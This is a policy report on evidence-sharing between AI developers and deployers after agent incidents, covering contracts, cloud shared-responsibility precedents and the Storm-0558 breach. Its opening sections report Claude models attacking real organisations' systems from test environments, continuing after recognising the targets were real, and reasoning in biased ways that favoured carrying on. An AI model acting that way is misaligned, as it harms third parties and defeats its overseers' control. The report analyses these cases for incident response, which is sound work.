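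Irregular went further and argued that the incident showed nothing particularly notable about any specific model. That seems too strong, because the duplicate name explains how Claude found the company but not why it carried on. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

The January incident had a different cause. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so failed because of an error in Anthropic's scaffold. The model tried to give up seven more times, and in the meantime broke into someone else's machine. Irregular could not have corrected the command because Anthropic controlled the software.

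### How the developer's diagnosis changed

In July, Anthropic judged that the three incidents it had found were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude had repeatedly described the real systems as part of a simulation in its reasoning, and Anthropic largely took this at face value. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. It now saw two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, which favoured whatever conclusion let the model continue, and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

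Anthropic mainly read the model's actions and reasoning closely, but it also questioned the model and ran experiments. In one experiment, it showed each tool result from the incident in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion at only 1% of its actions. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence, but it rarely did so during the task.

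Anthropic then returned Mythos 5 to the point just before it committed to publishing the package, and added further evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45%. The model's belief that it was in a simulation therefore largely fails the removal test, because making the model doubt that belief did not make it behave much better. Only an explicit line stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

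Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was real, so adding more evidence of this made almost no difference. It still acted against the company in about 67% of replays, compared with 69% before. When Anthropic added a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted, the rate fell to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read information and changed nothing. A firm note from the operator brought the rate to zero. Two Claude models had attacked real organisations from test environments run by the same company, but a fix that worked for one might have done little for the other.

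In July, Anthropic had drawn some optimism from an internal research model that stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When Anthropic replayed that moment and let the model continue for up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of attempts, so it may have stopped in the original run by luck. AISI or PocketOS would risk being misled in the same way if they drew conclusions from a single transcript.

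Anthropic inserted a reminder to Mythos 5 that it could touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it received before acting, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A rule at the top of a system prompt may therefore have much less effect after hundreds of steps than at the start, and a deployer who tests it only in short conversations would not notice this.

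Irregular could have run some of these experiments itself, since they involved changing a document or a tool's output. Others required the full reasoning trace, because Anthropic restarted models partway through long transcripts and sometimes wrote new sentences into their reasoning. Anthropic also used a program that turns a model's activations into prose. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the program's output suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence, because the program can produce descriptions that have no basis in the model.

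### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning but found no definitive root cause. Milder forms had appeared during training, such as reasoning that a forbidden shortcut was acceptable because the tests would not check for it. These had not become more common as training went on, so training did not seem to be rewarding them directly.

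It did find a decision that probably made matters worse. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks designed to teach the model about boundaries. Some of these tasks were impossible, and the model could earn a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic suspected that the tasks made the model lazy, and its staff found the other version much more usable, so it released that version, which it now calls a mistake.

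To check this, Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint partway through, using a wider range of such tasks. The resulting model averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This kind of comparison could help settle Anthropic's disagreement with AISI about why newer models behave better, but it does not yet, because Anthropic measured the difference in simulated scenarios, where a model that had become better at recognising tests might also score well.

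The same doubt applies to Anthropic's tests of its newer models. In 150 simulated runs of a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82%, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only when their reasoning correctly described the environment as fake.

An outsider could not have discovered the choice between the two versions of Mythos 5 even from complete logs, and Anthropic could not have learned from the model weights that a fictional company shared its name with a real one. Anthropic believes that none of these incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended, so Irregular's environment passes the removal test whatever was wrong with the models. Irregular concluded that companies need to agree before an incident on how they will share evidence such as model transcripts.

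## What deployers and developers need to tell each other, and what confidentiality prevents

An agreement of that kind would have to specify what each company sends and when. Ezell and colleagues have a detailed proposal, though they wrote it mainly for reports to incident databases and outside investigators. They want every incident report to include the exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings such as temperature, links to public documentation, and a basic description of the agent's tools. They also want developers and deployers to keep more sensitive material, such as complete logs and change records, and give it to investigators on request.

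The same split can work between two companies. This table applies it to a deployer and a developer, and adds a description of the harm, known faults and similar cases at other customers.

| Sender | Information | When to send it | Causes it helps to tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Description of the harm, and why the action was wrong | First message | A forbidden action, or a permitted one that turned out badly |
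| Deployer | Timestamps and request identifiers | First message | A change on the developer's side, or a change in the deployer's documents or software |
| Deployer | Transcripts, with retrieved documents and tool results | Redacted at first, complete on request | A false document or injected instructions, or a tendency of the model |
| Deployer | System prompt and user's request | Redacted at first, complete on request | Ambiguous instructions, or disregard of clear ones |
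| Deployer | Tool definitions and versions | First message | A faulty or malicious tool, or misuse of a working one |
| Deployer | Permissions, and how the agent got its credentials | Outline at first, details on request | Access the deployer granted, or access the agent found for itself |
| Developer | Exact model version and settings | First reply | A model update or substitution, or a change in the scaffold |
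| Developer | Known faults in the model or servers | First reply | A server fault, or a problem in the weights |
| Developer | Change records for training and software | On request | A recent change, or a long-standing tendency |
| Developer | Relevant reasoning | On request | A misread instruction, or a rule the model recognised and broke |
| Developer | Similar cases at other customers | On request | A fault in one deployment, or a general tendency |
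| Developer | Internal test results | On request | A known weakness, or behaviour that only this set-up provokes |

A deployer should send the developer timestamps and identifiers straight away, because the developer needs them to find its own copy of the conversation and may delete that copy within about a month. Ezell and colleagues would instead store them with the complete logs.

The agent's logs may omit some useful details. Ezell and colleagues want companies to record the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. For the advisory firm, that would include the client's balance and any pending orders. They also want to know whether the agent used the user's credentials or the developer's, or created its own account. Users may be the only people who know some of this, such as which permissions they granted, so Ezell and colleagues suggest asking them to volunteer diagnostic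 information, as many software companies already do.

The exchange will probably take several rounds. Sidhu and colleagues found no consensus on whether an incident report should contain enough information to establish the cause or only enough to identify incidents that need investigating. The firm's first message to the developer only needs to identify the incident. If the developer replies that it changed the model the day before the first bad recommendation, the firm should compare answers saved before and after that date. If the developer finds the same recommendation at other customers, who use different documents, the firm has much less reason to suspect its own retrieval store.

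### Reasons for withholding evidence

The advisory firm's transcripts contain its clients' names, savings and plans, so its lawyers may object to sending them. But the developer's systems have usually processed those conversations already, and Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) lists debugging as one of its purposes for processing customers' data. The firm has more reason to be careful with records the developer never received, such as a client's complaint or account history. It can replace the names, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that had supposedly been made safe. Privacy is a good reason to send only a few conversations and limit who reads them, but a much weaker reason to send none.

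Companies can also be selective about privacy. The New York Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, and wanted records of ChatGPT's output to users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected on privacy grounds. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) points out that OpenAI had itself used such data to train models.

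Both sides have trade secrets. A developer may not want to reveal its training data or how it rewards a model. In another copyright case, Meta said it withheld the mix of data behind its Llama 2 model for competitive reasons. The advisory firm may want to protect its prompts and its list of approved products, especially if the developer is OpenAI, which sells a version of ChatGPT for financial services.

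Companies that want to protect a secret often offer a general description instead, which may not be enough. Cen and colleagues describe an audit of the source code of FST, a program for analysing DNA evidence. The audit found that FST excluded some weakly informative parts of the DNA, which could make a suspect look more likely to be guilty. Nobody could have learned of this exclusion from the description of the method. The auditors had the code only because a judge had ordered its disclosure in an earlier case. For a similar program, TrueAllele, courts declined to compel disclosure of the source code in 21 of the 24 proceedings that Cen and colleagues examined.

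A general account of a model's training could likewise omit the one reward that caused the problem. But the deployer rarely needs all the confidential information. The advisory firm needs to know whether training rewarded the model for closing sales, and the developer can answer that without sharing the training data or the rest of the reward design.

A few dozen reasoning traces from one incident would probably be of little use to a competitor for training, though developers have serious reason to worry about this if every customer gets every trace. OpenAI and Anthropic already prohibit customers from using their services to build competing models. But enforcing a contract cannot retrieve a leaked trace, so a developer might reasonably insist that the deployer's investigators read the traces without taking copies.

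The security risk of sharing incident details depends largely on who receives them. A full public account of how a malicious email got past an agent's defences could help other attackers. Ezell and colleagues note that public advisories about the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's Copilot left out sensitive details that would explain why the agent obeyed the email. After fixing such a flaw, the developer has much less reason to keep those details from an affected customer. Even before the fix, the customer needs to know which tool or data source to disconnect.

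Lawyers often direct the investigation of a serious incident, partly so that *legal privilege* will keep their advice confidential if the case goes to court. Giving their report to another company can forfeit that protection. But privilege generally covers communications made to get legal advice, not the underlying facts, so the deployer can share its logs and the developer its version history without sharing their lawyers' analysis. Writing the factual timeline as a separate document from the start makes this easier.

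Fear of liability is probably the hardest objection to overcome, because it is often justified. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an association of leading AI developers, information sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. A developer that admits a training error to one customer may be giving evidence to every customer with the same problem, and a deployer that admits that it set permissions too loosely may be helping its own client sue it.

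Companies can reduce this risk by agreeing that sharing information is not an admission of fault. Anthropic's addendum has such a clause for notices about breaches of its security, and a contract could do the same for harm caused by an agent. Even with such a clause, a client's lawyers will want to see the developer's records if those records show that the developer knew about the fault and did nothing.

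A deployer may be unable to force disclosure through the courts. Cen and colleagues describe a "Catch-22" in which the side seeking evidence needs that evidence to justify its request. They add that developers have stronger protection when they are not a party to the case, which is likely when an organisation has bought an AI system rather than built it. If a client sued only the advisory firm, the firm might have to defend the assistant's behaviour without the developer's evidence.

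### What the standard business terms require

A contract under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* or the May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* would entitle the firm to little help from the developer. Each company also has an addendum on personal data, and OpenAI's is called the *Data Processing Addendum* (2025).

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | May go only to employees, agents and advisers who need it, unless the law requires disclosure | May go only to affiliates, employees, contractors and agents who need it, unless the law requires disclosure |
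| Customer's inputs and outputs | No training on them; debugging is a permitted purpose | Use only to provide the service, follow the law, enforce policies and prevent abuse, unless the customer agrees to more |
| Notice of an incident | Within 48 hours of learning that a breach of its security has affected the customer's personal data | Without undue delay after learning of a breach affecting the customer's personal data |
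| Help after an incident | Reasonable cooperation with the customer's investigation of that breach | Reasonable help with the customer's data protection duties after that breach |
| Limit on liability | Fees paid in the previous 12 months, with an exception for indemnities | Fees paid in the previous 12 months, with exceptions including gross negligence and indemnities |

Neither company's terms include a general duty to help a customer find out why an agent misbehaved. The duties to notify and assist apply to security breaches that affect personal data. If the advisory firm's assistant uses valid credentials to move a client's money, nobody has broken into the developer's systems, so those duties do not apply. Anthropic has permission to debug but no obligation to do so, and OpenAI expressly declines to promise to correct defects.

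OpenAI promises to email customers if an update materially reduces what a service can do. That promise might not cover an update that makes a model more likely to recommend a fraudulent product, since the model could still do everything it did before.

Customers have a broader duty to answer questions than Anthropic does. They must cooperate with reasonable requests for information about whether they are following Anthropic's usage policy, but have no matching right to ask how the model was behaving. They can audit Anthropic's handling of personal data, usually no more than once a year and at their own expense. They may use the results only to meet regulatory audit requirements or confirm that Anthropic is complying with the addendum, so they could not use an audit to investigate an agent.

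The firm might be entitled to more cooperation if its client sued the developer. OpenAI's customers agree to *indemnify* it (cover its costs) when someone brings a claim related to the customer's application. In return, OpenAI must reasonably cooperate in defending or investigating the claim. Anthropic has a similar arrangement for claims related to a customer's inputs or prohibited uses of its service. But this cooperation is meant to defeat the client's claim, which a company can do without finding out why its agent failed, though the process may still produce useful evidence about the cause.

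OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also include terms added specifically for agents. They make customers responsible for supervising OpenAI's "dots" and related agentic features, and for what these do on their behalf. If an agent makes a mistaken payment, the customer must promptly raise it with the bank or payment provider. That may be the best way to recover the money, but the bank will not know why the model made the payment.

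The liability limits make it less risky for a developer to be open with its customer, but they also reduce what the developer could lose by doing nothing. Suppose the firm pays $4,000 a month for the model and the agent loses $2 million of clients' savings. Under either company's usual limit, the firm could recover at most 12 months of payments, or $48,000, from the developer. The limit does not bind the clients, who never agreed to it. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports that OpenAI's newer agreement, issued in January 2026, also limits recovery to 12 months of payments.

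A Google Cloud agreement published by a reseller to the US government similarly restricts how each side can use the other's confidential information. According to an automated summary by ConductAtlas, Google Cloud disclaims all warranties as far as the law allows, and may log and review prompts if its tools detect a possible policy violation. It must also give 12 months' notice before it discontinues a service, which could give a deployer time to finish its replays.

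### How confidentiality affects the rest of the chain

Confidentiality clauses make it especially hard to share similar cases. Anthropic treats each customer's inputs and outputs as that customer's confidential information, so it cannot simply show the advisory firm a transcript from another bank. It could perhaps tell the firm that it had found the same behaviour at four other customers, without naming them or quoting their conversations, but the terms do not require Anthropic to look for such cases.

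If the firm bought its assistant from an application maker, the developer might explain the fault to the application maker in confidence. Under either developer's terms, the application maker could then share the explanation with certain people working for it, but not with the firm, which is its customer. As a result, the firm might be the only company in the chain that does not know why its clients lost money. To prevent this, the application maker's contract with the developer should allow it to share findings with affected customers.

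The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement also bars either side from making public statements about their relationship without written permission. A deployer can still describe what its agent did, but naming OpenAI as the supplier might break this rule. Other deployers could then read about the incident without learning that they use the same model.

A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms before anything goes wrong. The most useful terms would require the developer to preserve relevant records as soon as the customer reports an incident, and to confirm the model version and any known faults within a few days. Companies should also agree in advance on how the developer can use a harmful conversation. OpenAI needs the customer's explicit agreement before it uses customer content to improve its services, and Anthropic's terms prohibit training on customer content. Without an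 exception, a developer might be able to use the conversation to diagnose the fault but not to train the model to correct it.

### Sharing part of the evidence

Disputes over access often focus on whether one company will hand over a particular item, such as the training data. Cen and colleagues suggest asking instead what the other side needs to find out, because different kinds of access can often answer the same question. For example, a developer that will not release its source code might offer test results and supervised use of the system.

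Redacted transcripts are usually the easiest option, and Ezell and colleagues recommend them for incident reports. They work well if the suspected cause is in the conversation, such as an ambiguous instruction. But redaction can remove the cause along with the personal data. For example, an attacker's instructions may be in a client email that the firm has blacked out. It would be better for the firm to replace names and figures with realistic substitutes, then replay both the original and the edited conversation. If the harmful behaviour is much rarer in the edited version, the firm has probably removed something important.

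A developer can also answer questions without releasing the data behind the answers. In the New York Times case, for example, the court appears to have settled on a method in which news publishers supply web addresses and six-word sequences from their articles, and OpenAI searches its training data for them. Cen and colleagues note that this search could miss articles that someone had paraphrased or republished elsewhere in short extracts.

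The advisory firm could similarly give the developer the name of the fraudulent product and ask how often it occurs in the fine-tuning data. A high count would support the theory that the data was poisoned. A count of zero would be less informative, because an attacker could have planted examples that describe the product without naming it. The firm would also have to trust the developer to search properly. It could include a test question whose answer it already knows, such as how many requests it sent on a particular day, though this would catch a careless developer more reliably than a dishonest one.

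Supervised reading requires less trust, because the deployer's investigators see the evidence themselves. Ezell and colleagues propose on-site access for serious incidents, or a special interface to the model's internals, with technical support from the developer. Before the current method, OpenAI had tried something similar with the publishers, giving them two virtual machines on which to search its training data. The publishers' lawyers spent more than 150 hours on the work, and then the programs and search results on one machine were deleted. The Times blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI said the publishers had mishandled the machine.

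Investigators who work on a developer's computers should be able to keep a separate record of their searches, even if they cannot copy the data. They also need enough expertise and computing power to use their access, and many deployers would have neither. An advisory firm allowed to inspect a model's activations for a week, for example, would probably learn very little without outside help.

The companies could instead give their evidence to a neutral recipient, who would examine both sets and report only the conclusions. Ezell and colleagues point to the British and American AI safety institutes, which together tested OpenAI's o1 before its release, as a model for collaborative work. In the advisory firm's case, the recipient could read the firm's client records alongside the developer's full reasoning traces without either company seeing the other's secrets. Both companies would have to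 consent, since the recipient would not be working for just one of them.

This arrangement seems best for the hardest cases, where a full explanation requires sensitive evidence from both companies. It is excessive for a false document or a known server fault, which the companies can usually identify with a redacted transcript and a few honest answers. The neutral recipient has to be competent and independent, because the companies cannot fully check a conclusion based on evidence that only the recipient has seen in full.

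### What developers share with one another

Leading developers already have an agreement to share some safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's members signed it in March 2025, and have since tried it out among six companies: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Information must concern one of three subjects:

- vulnerabilities and other flaws, such as ways around a model's safeguards
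- threats of unauthorised access to a model or manipulation of it
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons and dangerous autonomy

The Forum's information sharing does not include companies simply because they deploy AI. Its members Amazon and Microsoft also run agents and host other companies' models, but the Forum describes its members as organisations at the frontier of AI development. It plans to include other frontier AI companies, explore sharing with governments, and distribute safety tools more widely. Deployers might therefore benefit from the tools, but they would not receive the shared information. The Forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements in safety and security at member companies, but its brief does not describe any.

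The agreement would cover the advisory firm's incident only if it had certain causes. Poisoned training data clearly qualifies, because the Frontier Model Forum lists data poisoning as an example of a vulnerability. If ordinary training had made the model too eager to close sales, a developer might call that a weakness, but the Forum's examples in this category are ways to attack a model or bypass its safeguards. Misalignment that causes modest harm at many companies could easily fall outside the agreement.

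The agreement also limits members to nine uses of the information, including improving safeguards, testing models and preparing for incidents. None expressly covers warning a customer. A developer that learned of a flaw from a competitor could fix its own model, but might need permission to tell deployers why.

The Forum has good reasons for keeping the agreement narrow. It wants to give the people working on a particular risk information they can act on, and it had to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. A channel open to thousands of deployers would be much harder to secure, and most of them have no use for details of a new attack on a model's safeguards.

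But companies outside the agreement can have information that its members need. Irregular, for example, is not one of the six, yet it was the one that could see the same problem in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

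## The cloud shared-responsibility model as a precedent

Companies that keep their data on Amazon's or Microsoft's computers had a similar problem before AI agents existed. After a break-in, the customer knows which of its data matters, but the cloud company holds many of the records that would show how the intruder got in. Cloud companies, standards bodies and regulators have worked for years on arrangements to deal with this, and several organisations now propose the same arrangements for AI.

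### How cloud companies divide security duties

A *shared responsibility model* divides security tasks between a cloud company and its customer. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* separates security "of" the cloud, which is Amazon's job, from security "in" the cloud, which is the customer's. Amazon protects the buildings, the hardware, the networks and the software that runs its services. Customers protect their data, decide who can reach it, and secure any software they install.

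The division of responsibility depends on the kind of service. A customer that rents a virtual computer (Amazon's EC2, for example) has to update the operating system and configure the firewall. If it uses Amazon's storage service S3 instead, Amazon runs the operating system and the platform, and the customer manages its files, encryption options and permissions. A customer that uses finished software, such as an email service, manages even less. But according to Microsoft, customers are always responsible for their data, their accounts, the devices they connect with, and who has access.

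| | Rented infrastructure | Managed platform | Finished software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud example | Amazon EC2 | Amazon S3 | Microsoft's email service |
| Host secures | Buildings, hardware, networks | The same, plus the operating system and platform | The same, plus the application |
| Customer secures | Operating system, applications, firewall, data, access | Its own applications, data, access | Data, accounts, devices, access |
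| Nearest AI arrangement | Downloaded weights on rented machines | A closed model reached through an API | A finished assistant |

Some tasks fall to both the provider and the customer. Amazon and a customer renting a virtual computer both have to install security updates, for example, but Amazon updates its infrastructure and the customer updates its own operating system. AWS describes such tasks as applying to the two layers "in completely separate contexts or perspectives". If an intruder gets in through an outdated program, investigators can usually tell whose program it was. But the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, warns that the division of responsibility isn't always clear-cut.

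### Investigating a breach on someone else's computers

*Digital forensics* means finding and examining evidence of what happened on a computer or network. A company that owns its servers can copy an entire disk. A cloud customer often can't, because the disk may hold other customers' data and the evidence may be spread across many machines. The customer also tends to see less when the host manages more of the system. On a rented virtual computer, the customer can read the operating system's logs, but on a storage service it has only the logs the host makes available.

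Herman, Iorga and colleagues (2020) catalogued these difficulties for the US standards agency NIST in a document known as NISTIR 8006. They found 62, which Herman, Iorga and colleagues (2024), in *NIST Cloud Computing Forensic Reference Architecture*, summarise in nine categories. Many would be familiar to anyone investigating an AI agent:

- short-lived evidence, and evidence scattered across large systems
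- records that investigators cannot open without exposing another customer's secrets
- logs from different companies with timestamps that do not match
- contracts that leave out terms an investigation needs
- dependence on the host's competence, cooperation and honesty in collecting evidence
- record-keepers at the host who know little about evidence

A host may also have a financial reason to keep poor records. Martin Herman, lead author on both documents, told Nextgov that a cloud provider with better records might have to find and process them when investigators asked, which would take staff and computing power (*NIST Calls for Standards to Improve Forensic Capabilities in the Cloud*, 2020). An AI developer has the same incentive.

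The 2024 document aims to address the problem earlier. It lists 347 functions of a typical cloud system and identifies which of the 62 difficulties affect each one. A difficulty counts as affecting a function if overcoming it would make the function easier to investigate. System designers and customers choosing a provider can use the results. A deployer could do something similar before signing a contract for a model, by picking a plausible incident and asking the developer which records would exist a month later.

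### The 2023 theft of email from Microsoft's cloud

In May and June 2023, a hacking group called Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, got into the Microsoft-hosted mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The group took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government officials and private experts.

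Microsoft's email service lets people in when they present a *token*, a digital pass that Microsoft signs with a secret key. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key from 2016, which Microsoft had planned to retire in March 2021. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it work for business and government accounts too, so the group could access almost any account on the service.

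The State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 15 June its security team saw unusual access to its email, and the next day an alert the team had written, "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times. The alert depended on MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mailboxes that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. Few if any of the other victims had one. The State Department also knew how to use the log. The alert had given false alarms before, and the team had three years' experience of investigating odd access to mailboxes. Few organisations examined this log closely, and smaller ones would have found it difficult to do so.

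The US Commerce Department learned of the breach from Microsoft a week later. Microsoft then switched on the premium logs, but they covered only activity from then on, because Microsoft had not collected the data while Commerce lacked the licence. Microsoft first told Commerce that the intruders' access began on 21 June, but audit logs it provided later showed access on 6 June.

British victims also lacked the premium logs, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre could not properly check what Microsoft told it about earlier activity. Based on Microsoft's initial advice, the centre wrongly suspected that the hackers were stealing tokens from victims' devices, and spent two days collecting as many of those devices as it could.

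CISA, the US cyber defence agency, tried to reproduce the attack. It could not forge a token without the stolen key, so it generated its own tokens and imitated the remaining steps. The test showed that the attack unavoidably left entries in the premium log, so other agencies knew how to look for the intruders. The test could not show how the key had left Microsoft, and an AI deployer's replays are limited in much the same way.

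Microsoft could not explain the theft of the key either, though it owned all the systems involved. It investigated 46 hypotheses, including that a quantum computer had broken the encryption. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked through a *crash dump*, a file saved when a program fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the Board in November but did not correct its public statement until 12 March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had got the key, and did not have the logs to find out.

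The Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to such keys and keep those logs while a key is in use and for at least two years afterwards. An AI developer could similarly keep training records while a model is in service and for some years after retiring it.

The Board also wanted cloud companies to stop charging extra for security logs. Under its proposed minimum standard, the host would log every access to a customer's business data, including its own, give the customer these logs free, and keep them for at least six months by default. Microsoft had already announced in July 2023, under pressure from CISA, that standard customers would get logs previously reserved for premium customers, and that it would keep standard logs for 180 days instead of 90.

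### What EU financial firms can require of their suppliers

In the financial industry, the EU requires suppliers of digital services to help their customers after an incident. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies. Under Article 30, every contract they sign with a supplier of digital services must oblige the supplier to help with incidents related to its service, either free or at a price agreed beforehand, and to cooperate with the company's regulators.

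The contract must include more when the service supports a "critical or important" function, meaning roughly one whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. It must give the firm, an auditor the firm appoints and the firm's regulator unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and to copy relevant documents on site if they are critical to the supplier's operations. The supplier must also report developments that could materially affect its service. If an inspection would interfere with other customers' rights, the firm and the supplier can agree on another form of assurance.

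If the advisory firm were in the EU, DORA would probably entitle it to much more help than the standard terms of OpenAI or Anthropic, which provide for help mainly after breaches that affect personal data. A model supplied over the internet fits the Act's broad definition of a digital service, and an assistant that moves clients' money could well support a critical function. But if the firm bought the assistant from an application maker, its contract would be with the maker. The Act requires that contract to state whether and how the maker may subcontract critical work, so the firm should use those terms to secure the model developer's help.

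DORA may not cover every way an agent can go wrong. It defines an ICT-related incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of computer systems and harms data or services. A fraudulent document planted in the retrieval store would easily qualify. If a model pushes unsuitable products because its training rewarded closing sales, that might not qualify, since nobody has interfered with any system. The developer could then argue that its duty to assist did not apply, so the firm would do better to cover unexpected model behaviour explicitly in the contract.

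### Responsibility tables for AI and agents

*The Shared Responsibility Model for Responsible AI*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, recommends the cloud model as a blueprint for deciding who is accountable when AI causes harm. Microsoft already has an AI version with three layers. The platform layer includes the model's weights, its training data and the machines that run it. The application layer takes the user's request, adds context and connects the model to tools. The usage layer covers how people use the result. Microsoft generally gives each security task to whoever performs the work, and advises customers to start with finished products such as its own Copilot, which require the least expertise. But the customer of a finished product usually holds the fewest records, which makes an incident harder to investigate.

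In May 2026, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project hosted by the standards body OASIS, published a more detailed scheme, the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework*. It has five layers: business use, information, application, platform and model. Its main principle is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. The framework notes that Amazon had not published an AI version of its own shared-responsibility model.

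One of CoSAI's tables is particularly relevant to agents, because it divides up the text that a model receives.

| Part of the input | Deployer runs the model on rented machines | Managed platform | Finished product |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| System prompt | Deployer | Deployer | Application maker |
| Retrieved documents | Deployer | Shared | Application maker |
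| Planning and tool-calling prompts | Deployer | Agent platform company | Application maker |
| Built-in safety prompts | Developer | Developer | Developer |

If the advisory firm had this table in its contract, it would know whom to call about each part of a suspicious context window. But the entry for retrieved documents in a finished product looks doubtful, because many firms load their own documents into an assistant they have bought. The firm is far more likely than the application maker to notice that one of its documents recommends a fraudulent product.

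CoSAI also breaks its own rule of one accountable party. On a managed platform, it lists retrieved documents as "shared". It classifies agents by autonomy, from level 0, where a person does everything, to level 5, where people only review the agent's work afterwards. The user or deployer is mainly accountable for what the agent does at the two lowest levels, and the application maker at the next two. At the two highest levels, where incidents are likely to be the hardest to explain, the application maker shares accountability with the company that supplies the agent platform.

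The model's developer does not appear on this scale. In a separate table, CoSAI makes the developer accountable for the model's own safety systems. If an agent has a misaligned tendency, the developer could then be accountable for the tendency and somebody else for the behaviour it produced.

Different schemes also assign the same risk differently. Microsoft lists reducing the risk of prompt injection among the customer's duties, though it also says that platforms and applications need their own filters. CoSAI works through an injection that makes a customer service chatbot reveal personal data, and gives all four companies a part:

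- The developer is accountable for the model's susceptibility to such attacks, and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The cloud host is accountable for keeping customers' systems apart, which limits the damage.
- The application maker is accountable for filtering inputs and restricting what data the chatbot can reach.
- The deployer is accountable for classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot may use, and having a plan for incidents.

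CoSAI's division is the more useful one for an investigator because it gives each company a specific control to check.

### Logs, notice and audits for AI

The cloud precedent applies most strongly to evidence. The State Department detected the Storm-0558 intrusion because it had a log and knew how to use it, and a deployer with complete records of its agent's inputs and actions has a similar advantage. Six months of retention would also have covered the advisory firm's entire incident, while the developer's usual 30 days might not have.

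Giving away logs of who opened a mailbox cost Microsoft mostly licence fees and storage, because those logs reveal very little about how it builds its software. Reasoning traces are a harder case because OpenAI and Anthropic consider the full reasoning commercially valuable. CoSAI wants agent logs to include the model's reasoning "if available", which in practice would often mean a summary. A rule modelled on the Board's would therefore need an additional requirement, perhaps a duty to preserve the full trace and let investigators read it after a serious incident.

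The practice of notifying affected customers carries over well to AI. Only Microsoft could identify most of Storm-0558's victims, and similarly, only a developer may be able to see that one model is misbehaving at several customers. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies tell customers both what the companies know and what they don't, and promptly correct statements that turn out to be wrong. That advice suits AI developers too, since early diagnoses can change, as Anthropic's did when it investigated its models' break-ins from test environments. Notices also have to look genuine, since some of Storm-0558's victims ignored Microsoft's warnings because they thought they were spam.

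Audits carry over less completely from cloud services to AI models. Amazon's customers mostly rely on its compliance documents to check the controls it operates. This works tolerably for questions such as whether the host encrypts its disks, because an auditor can define the right answer in advance. Whether a model tends to push bad investments is an open research question. DORA's right to inspect would give an investigator access to the provider's premises, but not the expertise or computing power needed to answer that question.

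### When a harm belongs to no single layer

Storm-0558's access depended on both the loss of the key and the flaw in the checks. Both faults were in Microsoft's part of the system, and the customers had not misconfigured anything, so the division of responsibility between host and customer still made it clear that Microsoft had to fix them.

A model's behaviour does not divide so neatly. Training determines how the model will respond to every possible input, and the deployer's prompt, documents and tools determine which input it gets. Suppose a deployer replays an incident with two versions of the model and two versions of its system prompt, and gets these invented rates of harm:

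| | Earlier model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Clear prompt | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 0.2% | 8.0% |

Going back to the earlier model lowers the rate from 8.0% to 0.2%, a fall of 7.8 percentage points. Keeping the updated model and clarifying the prompt has the same effect. If each company's share of the blame were the harm its fix would prevent, the shares would add up to 15.6 points, although the whole rate is only 8.0%. The replays show that almost all of the harm comes from the combination of the updated model and the original prompt. Splitting the blame equally would be a reasonable convention, but the replays do not show that each company caused half of the harm.

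In the cloud, a confusing default setting and a careless customer can also combine to expose a database, and people argue about whose fault that is. But the setting does the same thing each time, so the host can document it and the customer can look it up. Nobody can document in advance how a model will respond to every prompt. Even if the deployer follows all of the developer's published advice and the model passes all of the developer's tests, the model and the deployer's system may still cause harm together.

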